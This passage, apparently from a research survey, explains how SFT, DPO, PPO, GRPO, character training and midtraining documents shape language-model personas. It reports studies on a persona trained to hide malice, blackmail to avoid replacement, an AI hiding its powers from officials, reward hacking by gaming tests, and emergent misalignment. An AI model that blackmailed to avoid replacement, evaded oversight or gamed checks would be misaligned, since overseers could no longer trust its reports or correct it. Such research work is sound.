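To test this explanation, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labelled the same side as preferred. With the contrast between answers restored, the methods had different effects. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, labelling support for immigration as preferred raised the share of supporting replies by 53 percentage points under DPO, by 15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO. When the SFT model rarely took the preferred stance, DPO made that stance more common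 but not dominant.

PPO hardly changed the model's stances because it penalizes departures from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. SimPO has no such penalty, but its training pressure fades once the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin. DPO multiplies the SFT model's probabilities, so a stance that starts out common becomes dominant more easily than a rare one.

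In these runs, DPO produced more drift with a larger β, whereas the formula for the best solution predicts less. Training of this length probably stops well short of that solution, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

RL changed the models little in both studies, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues set GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so the limit in their study was the lack of variety in the sampled answers. In the other study, the penalty kept the PPO model close to the SFT model. A developer who wants RL to change a model's stance would have to find more varied answers in the GRPO case and weaken the penalty in the PPO case.

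### A multiplier for DPO

The experiments so far measure the default persona. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a model responds when a prompt asks for another persona. Each prompt described a person and a situation and forced a choice between two options. Before and after each training stage, the researchers varied 57 attributes, such as the person's tolerance for risk, one at a time and measured how much the log odds of the choice changed.

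If training only made a model more responsive overall, we could multiply each attribute's effect before training by the same number to get its effect after training. With a multiplier of 1.4, attributes that moved the log odds by 0.5 and 1 before training would move them by 0.7 and 1.4 afterward. The table compares the error of the best single multiplier with the error of assuming no change.

| Model | Error left, base model to SFT | Error left, SFT to DPO |
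|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

SFT changed the pattern of effects, while DPO mostly scaled the existing pattern up or down. In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Small changes are easier to describe with a single scaling factor, which could favour DPO in this comparison, but OLMo 3 is a good check because SFT and DPO changed its effects by similar amounts.

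Raters' preference for familiar text could produce such a pattern, because it would raise every old probability to the same power, which multiplies all log odds by the same number. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. DPO must also do more than rescale, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the DPO stage in OLMo 3 weakened the evil and sycophantic persona vectors in particular. A model can keep the same pattern of responses to "a cautious retiree" and still become harder to push towards malice.

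### From opinions to a production model

Multiple-choice opinions in models of about 8 billion parameters are weak evidence of character. A one-digit answer doesn't show a model's voice, and siding with college graduates on a survey doesn't show whether it flatters users about their poems or admits that its code failed. The largest developers also train much bigger models for much longer, with rewards for whole replies or finished tasks. The experiments are most useful for showing how each training objective affects a tendency that the researchers can count.

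*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the role of SFT in production models. A team at Google DeepMind gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage and compared them with the released models. The team tested both kinds of model on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat, and also ran them on 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved remarkably like the released ones, which surprised the researchers, who had expected later stages such as RL to matter more. They don't extend the claim to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

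The result may overstate what SFT contributes as a method. Example answers often come from earlier models. If those models had been through RL, the new model would pick up their habits by imitating the answers, and an outsider would credit SFT with a trait that RL first produced. The experiment also doesn't measure voice or warmth.

A trait can be hard to remove even when we know where in training it enters. Google DeepMind followed up by filtering examples with undesirable properties out of the SFT data, and reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It looked closely at three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived agent test.

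### Sixty runs with a vague reward

GRPO kept the model fairly close to its starting character in the opinion experiment, where each question had a few possible answers and a matching answer earned the reward. It can move a model much further from its starting character when replies are open-ended and the reward specifies almost nothing.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about itself, its welfare, AI risk and moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. After each reply, a follow-up message asked the model to choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, and GRPO used that number. The model was given no criteria for a high score. In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up asked the model to grade its response, and in the other half it told the model that this was a chance to shape itself.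 The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly reward inflated ratings.

All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a different character. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, others wrote about bliss or love of the universe, and one filled its replies with incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Another wrote a grade into its answer, "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions called themselves Llama-3, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

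Zhong found that the trained models were largely consistent from one question to the next, which means many of them had fairly full personas. The claims of consciousness are weaker evidence, because many of the models had started to say "yes" to any question.

A likely cause of the spread is that the model being trained also rated its own replies, so the standard changed as the model did. If a run happened to sample a few ecstatic replies and rate them highly, GRPO would make such replies more common, and the altered model would then rate the next batch. Chance differences early in training could grow this way, with no fixed standard to make the runs converge again. But the post describes the work as a toy project and leaves most design choices untested, so the small model and the introspective prompts may have contributed as much as the vague reward.

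A reward can also discourage one persona without specifying another. *What am I, if not an AI?* (2026) used RL only to stop two models from identifying themselves as language models. Mistral 7B adopted the persona of a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B varied more, but most of its personas were rural, working-class Americans. The starting model seems to have shaped the new personas, as the persona selection view would predict, whereas chance played a larger role in Zhong's runs.

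### The methods side by side

The table combines the results of these experiments with the arithmetic from the previous section. Its entries are tendencies under typical settings, and a different penalty or longer training could change some of them.

| Method | What it sets | What it amplifies | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The first stances and voice; it can also replace an earlier preference with the mix in its examples | The most common answer, if the model always gives its top choice | Questions unlike its examples, which shift less |
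| DPO | How much the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, counted from the starting model | Contrasts within the pairs, especially where the starting model already leans that way | Whatever both answers share, and an old preference when the pairs are evenly split |
| PPO with a strong penalty | Little in the way of stance in these tests | Whatever the reward model favours, within the limit of the penalty | Most stances from SFT |
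| GRPO | Whatever the reward specifies; chance and the starting model supply the rest | Answers that beat others sampled for the same prompt | Answers that the model never samples, and habits so fixed that every sample shares them |

All of these comparisons test a model in one kind of situation, usually a short question. *RL creates split personas* argues that the main effect of heavy RL is to teach the model to choose personas by context and reward, much like the router described earlier. A model could then keep the considerate manner that SFT gave it in chat but cheat freely on programming tasks. The essay presents no new experiments. To test its claim, researchers would have to run the same five paths and compare how each model behaves in chat and on tasks such as programming.

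## Training a chosen character on purpose

In Zhong's sixty runs, the model's character depended mostly on chance. A developer who wants a particular character has to describe it in words and then find training data that teaches the model to behave that way.

### What developers write down

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published descriptions of how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution opens with a vision for Claude's character, and Anthropic calls the document a detailed description of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. It relies more on reasons and judgement than on rules, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases. A model trained on it would have to work out from general passages about honesty and kindness whether to mention the second "sad" in the leaves poem.

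OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, and a developer's override a user's. It covers character through defaults for tone and requirements for replies, such as a rule against sycophancy. Separate clauses are easier to test than a general description of character. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which each prompt targets one clause and a reply passes if it complies with that clause. Even so, the three AI judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues often disagreed about which replies complied.

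Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The 37-page document concentrates on human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. These rules limit a model's actions, but a model that reliably followed them would have a distinctly restrained and deferential character. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to build models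 on a revised version from 2027.

A published description doesn't reveal how a company trains on it, so researchers needed a procedure they could run themselves.

### From ten sentences to a nonchalant Llama

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training, including code, data and trained models. They gave eleven personas to each of three small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight of the personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and remorseful, mostly concern manner, and the other three concern values. The "flourishing" persona speaks hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one is gentle and validates people's feelings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. Their developers had already post-trained all three models, so the procedure replaces one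 default persona with another.

The nonchalant persona is a calm, relaxed assistant that keeps its advice simple and reminds people that most things aren't a big deal. For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona, for example, includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's early constitutions were instructions for a judge choosing between two replies, whereas a model can adopt first-person statements directly as a role. The researchers revised the wording of the statements after testing early versions of the trained models.

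They then turned the statements into preference pairs. They wrote several prompts by hand for each statement, had a larger Llama model generate many similar ones, and added an existing collection of varied requests. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered every prompt with the nonchalant constitution in its system prompt. The student (Llama, for example) answered the same prompts without it. The teacher's answer always counted as the preferred one, so no rater compared the two. For the leaves poem, the teacher might reply that the second "sad" is a bit much but an easy fix, while Llama might write a paragraph of praise and a list of suggestions. DPO, with β at 0.1, then made answers like the teacher's more probable relative to Llama's own.

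DPO teaches the student whatever differs between the two answers. GLM's answers differ from Llama's in vocabulary, length and layout as well as in nonchalance, so the student probably also learns some of GLM's style.

In the last stage, which the researchers call introspection, the partly trained model writes its own training data. It answered each of ten prompts for self-reflection 1,000 times. Asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, including an easy-going nature. The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same persona on both sides. In one, two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in extreme detail. The prose in the conversations was much more varied than in the biographies, which made the finished model less repetitive.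 The researchers completed the training with one pass of SFT on all 12,000 transcripts. Each stage produced a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and they merged the two.

When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied "I can't help with that." The version trained to be nonchalant also refused, but it said it wasn't really comfortable helping with that kind of thing, called steroids "pretty serious stuff" and recommended a consultation. Maiya and colleagues see this as typical of their method, which changes the manner of a reply more than its content.

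The transcripts contain little that the model couldn't already produce, since it wrote them itself. It can still learn from them because they show the persona in long conversations and in descriptions of itself, which the DPO pairs mostly leave out. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, writes in Interconnects that this data helped give the model a robust and pleasant character.

### Measuring the new character

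Because models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly, Maiya and colleagues had the models choose between traits. They gave the model a system prompt with two traits, drawn at random from about 150 such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructions to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replied to a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the reply displayed. Across 25,000 replies, each trait was an option about 330 times.

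The results give every trait an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings predict the outcome of a contest:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A trait with a lead of 200 points should win about 76% of the time.

After training, the traits' Elo ratings spread further apart, which means the models had stronger preferences. The flourishing and loving personas both chose arrogance and similar traits less often, but the flourishing one leaned more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. Misalignment training made models more argumentative and less remorseful. The constitutions mention only desired traits, and Maiya and colleagues take the drop in opposite traits as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the text. But Elo ratings are relative,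 so some traits had to fall as others rose. The better evidence is that the traits that fell were the ones a reader would expect.

The three models also became more alike. Before training, Qwen tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. The researchers compared how the models ranked all the traits using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

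Some of that agreement may come from the teacher rather than the constitution. The teacher, GLM, wrote the preferred answers for all three students and judged the contests. Sun and colleagues found that two models trained on the same chatbot's dialogues, without any constitution, became hard to tell apart. Repeating the experiment with the same constitution and a different teacher would separate the two causes.

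To see whether the persona had become the default, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to predict which of the eleven personas each reply came from. Models that had a persona only from a system prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a persona vector while the model writes, preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The character-trained models kept their personas best on average.

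In a second test, the original model first gave an ordinary reply. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue a conversation in which the assistant had so far behaved quite differently. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score in this test, which falls with missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are none. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those of an alternative.

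| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The self-conversations may explain much of the gain from introspection in the first two rows, since they gave the model practice in later turns. Gemma's 57% against prompting is too close to 50% to show an advantage, given a standard error of about 6 points. The researchers had the impression that Gemma already played prompted personas more realistically than the other two models. Steering sometimes failed badly. When asked whether vaccines are just a way for doctors to make money, a Llama steered to be sarcastic wrote in capitals and produced a very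 long chain of hyphenated words, while the character-trained one made dry remarks about internet research.

These results all come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. AI judges made most of the measurements, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias and circularity. The classifier identifies personas by how they write, so it could confirm that a model sounds loving but not that the model would tell a friend the truth about a bad plan.

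The paper reports little effect on general ability except for the misaligned persona, whose constitution asks for misleading answers. But its results show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by about 10 points with both.

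### What else a chosen trait changes

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, tested the loving Llama with a scoring method that doesn't rely on a single judge. Models in a group answer the same dilemmas and then judge one another's answers against a constitution, without knowing who wrote what. Judges that score well themselves get more influence. If T is a table of how much each model, as a judge, trusts each of the others, with every row adding up to one, the scores t are the solution of

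t = tT

A model's score is the trust it receives from judges, weighted by the judges' own scores. For N models, the method converts each score to an Elo rating of 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × score). Chang and colleagues concluded that the character training had worked.

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used this method to study what else the training had changed. The researchers scored eleven character-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on all eleven constitutions, which gave 121 results. They added Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the group so that it included some capable judges.

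When scored on its own constitution, the average trained model gained 156 points over the original Qwen, which means it received about two and a half times as much weighted trust. The model trained for sycophancy gained the most, at 241 points, and the one trained for goodness gained the least, at 15. The ten models not trained for goodness, including the nonchalant one, all scored lower on it than the original. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier post-training had already brought it close to its limit on goodness, so almost any further change would lower the score.

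Even the loving version became less good, and the goodness version became less loving. This may be because the two constitutions call for different behavior. The goodness constitution rewards hard truths and discourages middle positions, while the loving persona validates feelings. The goodness version would tell the poet about the second "sad" straight away, whereas the loving version would first ask about the sad town. A developer who wants both traits has to decide how to combine them, because training on only one constitution leaves the combination to chance.

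The most striking side effect was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. If training a seemingly harmless trait also makes a model malicious, a developer who tests only for the intended trait will miss the problem.

The examples can also be read more mildly. In one dilemma, an AI that manages a city's traffic could hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model began with "Oh yes!" and then mocked the idea of becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". A reader would take that as criticism of the plan, but a judge that missed the irony could count it as agreement. The scoring method adds to the doubt because it gives more influence to the models that score as most misaligned, and *Side Effects of Character Training* concedes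 that such models may be bad judges.

Other evidence is mixed. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sporting advice also scored higher on sarcasm, although nobody had trained them to be sarcastic. In *Context Awareness*, the sarcastic Llama became far more prone to emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, but in Qwen all eleven personas, including the sarcastic one, gave some protection.

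Prompting had different side effects from training. Qwen with the sarcastic constitution in its system prompt did not score as misaligned, because the judges treated its irony as a performance. A misaligned prompt raised Qwen's goodness score, because the model refused to follow it. Prompting was also less reliable. Training on the mathematical constitution produced a gain of 223 points, but using it as a prompt produced a loss of 26.

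The researchers then combined training and prompting for the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions. Training almost entirely determined how loving the model was, accounting for 95% of the variation that the two factors explained. The prompt had more influence than training on how misaligned the model was, accounting for 57% of that variation, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice. These percentages exclude effects specific to particular combinations of training and prompt. They also come from one model that its developer had already trained to be helpful and harmless, which probably made the loving character easier to keep.

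### Documents about the character

The methods described so far train the model on the character's own words. A developer can also train the model on documents about the character, such as articles, memos and stories, before it learns to chat. If the persona selection view is right, these documents should help. Researchers often add them in midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pre-training and post-training.

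In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wrote questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between a responsible action and a tempting harmful one, such as making its successor secretly loyal to its own values. For each of 2,671 questions, other models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, ranging from research papers to film summaries. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The synthetic text made up about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

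| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column matters more, because training a model on thousands of documents about a question comes close to teaching it the answer. Adding good examples helped there too, much more than removing bad ones did. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

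Developers may not need to start from scratch. Adding the good examples in an extra billion tokens at the end of base-model training left the post-trained model at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain as simple imitation.

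OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on part of the same document collection, then applied SFT and RL on reasoning problems, with no safety training. The good documents still helped on Tice and colleagues' questions, though less. On more realistic tests, including agent tasks, good and bad documents made no consistent difference. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios and suggests that more data, or another kind, might work better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, instead used RL to reward the desired traits. Their paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, reports gains beyond the domains used in training.

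Anthropic had more success when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) added stories about admirable AIs and documents discussing the company's constitution to a base model's training. In a fictional test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Neither the stories nor the documents targeted blackmail, and many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories showed the character's thinking as well as its actions, such as how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. The effect of the documents lasted through a later round of RL.

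Including reasons also helped in chat training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a tempting unethical option. This lowered the average rate of misconduct on three similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed why the option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient data, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of data that resembled the tests more closely, bringing the rate to about 1%. Most of that benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

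Documents taught models what the constitution contains better than chat did. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer, and models trained on the chat version recalled the facts less well. They suspect that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that the chat version may teach it only that the assistant makes such claims. But a model can know the character without fully adopting it. The trained models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

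### How easily later examples override the documents

Example answers often fit more than one motive. A model that praises a good poem could be honest or flattering. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues found that training a model on documents beforehand can shape which lesson it learns from ambiguous examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how well this works in models of up to 110 billion parameters.

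The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, and others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the researchers tested the largest model on cases where the motives conflict, the version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about cheap crews chose the cheapest one 92% of the time. The documents had determined which motive the model learned from the ambiguous assignments, as Li and colleagues' work predicts.

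The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. This is less surprising in the Bayesian picture, because only the contrary examples change the odds between the two motives. If each one multiplied the odds of profit-seeking over charter-following by just 1.1, 164 independent examples would multiply them by about six million. In a real post-training dataset, 2% of the replies could easily flatter the user.

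Training on documents also only partly taught models to follow rules that the example assignments never used. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the example assignments for this test required only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of what documents teach seems to come from the worked cases in them.

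Most of these results come from a single training run in an artificial setting, and the researchers expect that the largest developers have better methods. But one of their checks suggests that talking to a model may not reveal whether it has the chosen character. The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time could both recite its clauses, and they claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit.

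## Why a trait trained in one setting appears in others

A trait that developers train in particular settings, such as under one system prompt or on one kind of task, can appear in others where nobody wanted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case, in which ChatGPT's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. A reward during RL encouraged that style. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", typically in metaphors, had risen by 175%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4. By then, Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

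OpenAI compared RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness, but it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that over training the two words increased by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. This is compatible with the words being heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. Suppose the share of responses that mention goblins rises from 1% to 10% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Both rates grow tenfold, and Nerdy responses contain about 72% of the goblin mentions before and after. The similar relative growth suggests that training strengthened a tendency the model has under all the prompts.

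OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that starts when the reward favours playful replies, some of which mention a goblin. RL makes the word more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs become example answers for SFT. A model trained on them produces the word even more often. In the SFT data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

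OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins and five other creatures.

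OpenAI did not publish results from a training run without the reward, or figures that separate direct transfer during RL from imitation of outputs reused as training data. The growth without the Nerdy prompt is good evidence of direct transfer. The evidence for imitation comes from the contents of GPT-5.5's training data.

### A default persona beneath the others

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why some habits spread beyond the prompt they were trained under while others don't. It proposes that a model's default persona still influences its behaviour when a prompt asks for another character, called a local persona. On this account, if the training prompt brings out something close to the default persona, training changes the default persona and the habit spreads. If the prompt brings out a distant persona, training mostly changes that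 persona and the habit stays with it.

To test this, they needed a measure of how far a habit had spread:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

The average leaves out any prompt that explicitly asks for the habit. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of its replies under the training prompt and in 50%, 40% and 30% under three others. The average of the others is 40%, so the narrowness is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. If the other rates were 2%, 1% and 0%, it would be 59 points. A model that never mentions goblins would score 0, so a low score indicates that a habit has spread only when the model has learned it. The measure also compares percentage points rather than relative increases, so ChatGPT's goblin mentions could count as narrow even if they had become several times more frequent in every setting.

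The researchers used SFT to teach four behaviours to Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, confirming users' answers with praise, and reward hacking, here meaning writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour in each model under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", angel and merchant personas, the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and a string of random characters.

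Before this training, they ran the original models on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged the activations at the end of the input. They measured a prompt's distance from the default persona as one minus the cosine similarity between its average activation and the average with no added system prompt, so a distance of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction.

Habits trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues say distance can be used to rank training prompts but can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

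Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to find which parts of the input the habit depends on. They replaced some of the trained model's activations with those of the original model and checked whether the new behaviour weakened. They did this at the system prompt, which differs between contexts, and at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in all of them. For goblins and reward hacking, narrow habits depended more on the activations at the system prompt, and broad ones more on those at the shared markers. In a model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the shared markers at a single layer cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

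### Similar personas or merely similar prompts?

These results may have little to do with personas. The vector for each prompt is the prompt's average effect on the activations, whatever the cause, so even the random characters have a "persona vector". Perhaps a model simply learns to mention goblins after text that resembles the training prompt, and "You are a helpful assistant" resembles its usual input.

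*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives this objection some support. Its experiments trained models with irrelevant fixed lines, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, and tested them without those lines. In five of seven set-ups, at least some irrelevant lines weakened a trained trait outside the training context, although in a set-up that taught Spanish and capital letters they made the traits spread more. A fact about Venus doesn't describe a character, so a model can evidently tie a trait to an arbitrary cue. But the cue has to be constant. When thousands of rewordings replaced a fixed prompt that described the unwanted trait, the traits, including the unwanted ones, usually spread more widely again.

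Arbitrary cues confined a trait much less in one of Zhao and colleagues' own tests. They trained Llama on risky financial advice with a fixed one-line system prompt, then asked it general questions. When the line was a meaningless session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with that line and 49% of the time under other prompts. When the line described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the figures were 67% and 28%. The persona confined the misbehaviour better than the number did, but this is only one persona.

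A stronger test changes how a model responds to a prompt without changing the prompt's wording. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to answer 8,000 web texts under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught the model a new habit under the same line. For comparison, they trained other copies to answer under the Nerdy line as an amnesiac would, or did similar training on an unrelated prompt. The last three columns give the narrowness of the new habit in percentage points.

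| Training beforehand | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy line, default answers | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy line, amnesiac's answers | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Unrelated prompt, amnesiac's answers | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the Nerdy line close to the default made all three habits spread further. The wording never changed, so similar wording can't fully explain the spread. Some of the drop in sycophancy probably came from the extra training, because the unrelated prompt also produced a 9-point drop. The goblin habit stayed largely confined even though the distance between the Nerdy line and the default had fallen by 94%, so something besides distance must affect that habit.

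The experiment still doesn't show that personas explain the result. Training a model to answer identically under two prompts teaches it to ignore the difference between them, so a habit it learns under one should also appear under the other. The same would presumably happen if the prompts differed only by a fact about Venus. To isolate the role of personas, researchers could compare prompts that change the model's character with prompts that shift its activations just as much but change only the topic or format.

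The content of a training prompt seems to matter. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt that gave the model an uncompromisingly honest persona during training made them admit more, while one that only told it to admit factual errors made them admit less. The persona gives the model a broader character to learn than the instruction does. According to the paper, the effects of such prompts are not always straightforward and need tuning case by case.

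Earlier training also affects how far a trait spreads. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy under another prompt, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. This may help explain why ChatGPT's goblins spread further than those in the table, which, without earlier training, barely appeared outside the Nerdy line. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, and any stage that brings the Nerdy persona closer to the default would help a habit spread beyond that persona.

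### Confining a habit to its prompt

If habits spread through the default persona, holding that persona still should confine them. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to SFT:

loss = task loss + KL( original model with no system prompt ‖ model in training with no system prompt )

The task loss teaches the habit under the training prompt, while a KL penalty discourages changes to the model's original answers when there is no system prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under others. With the penalty, they did so in 61% and 4.5% of replies, respectively. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty was never applied to those other prompts, so its effect on them supports the idea of a shared component.

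The researchers then tried a version of the penalty in RL. They trained Qwen with GRPO on programming problems in which the model could define its own test function, and a function that checked nothing earned the same reward as a correct solution. The table gives the results under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and the hacking rate under a prompt that forbade hacking. For inoculation prompting, the training prompt instead described the loophole and allowed the model to use it.

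| Method | Correct solutions | Hacking | Hacking when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
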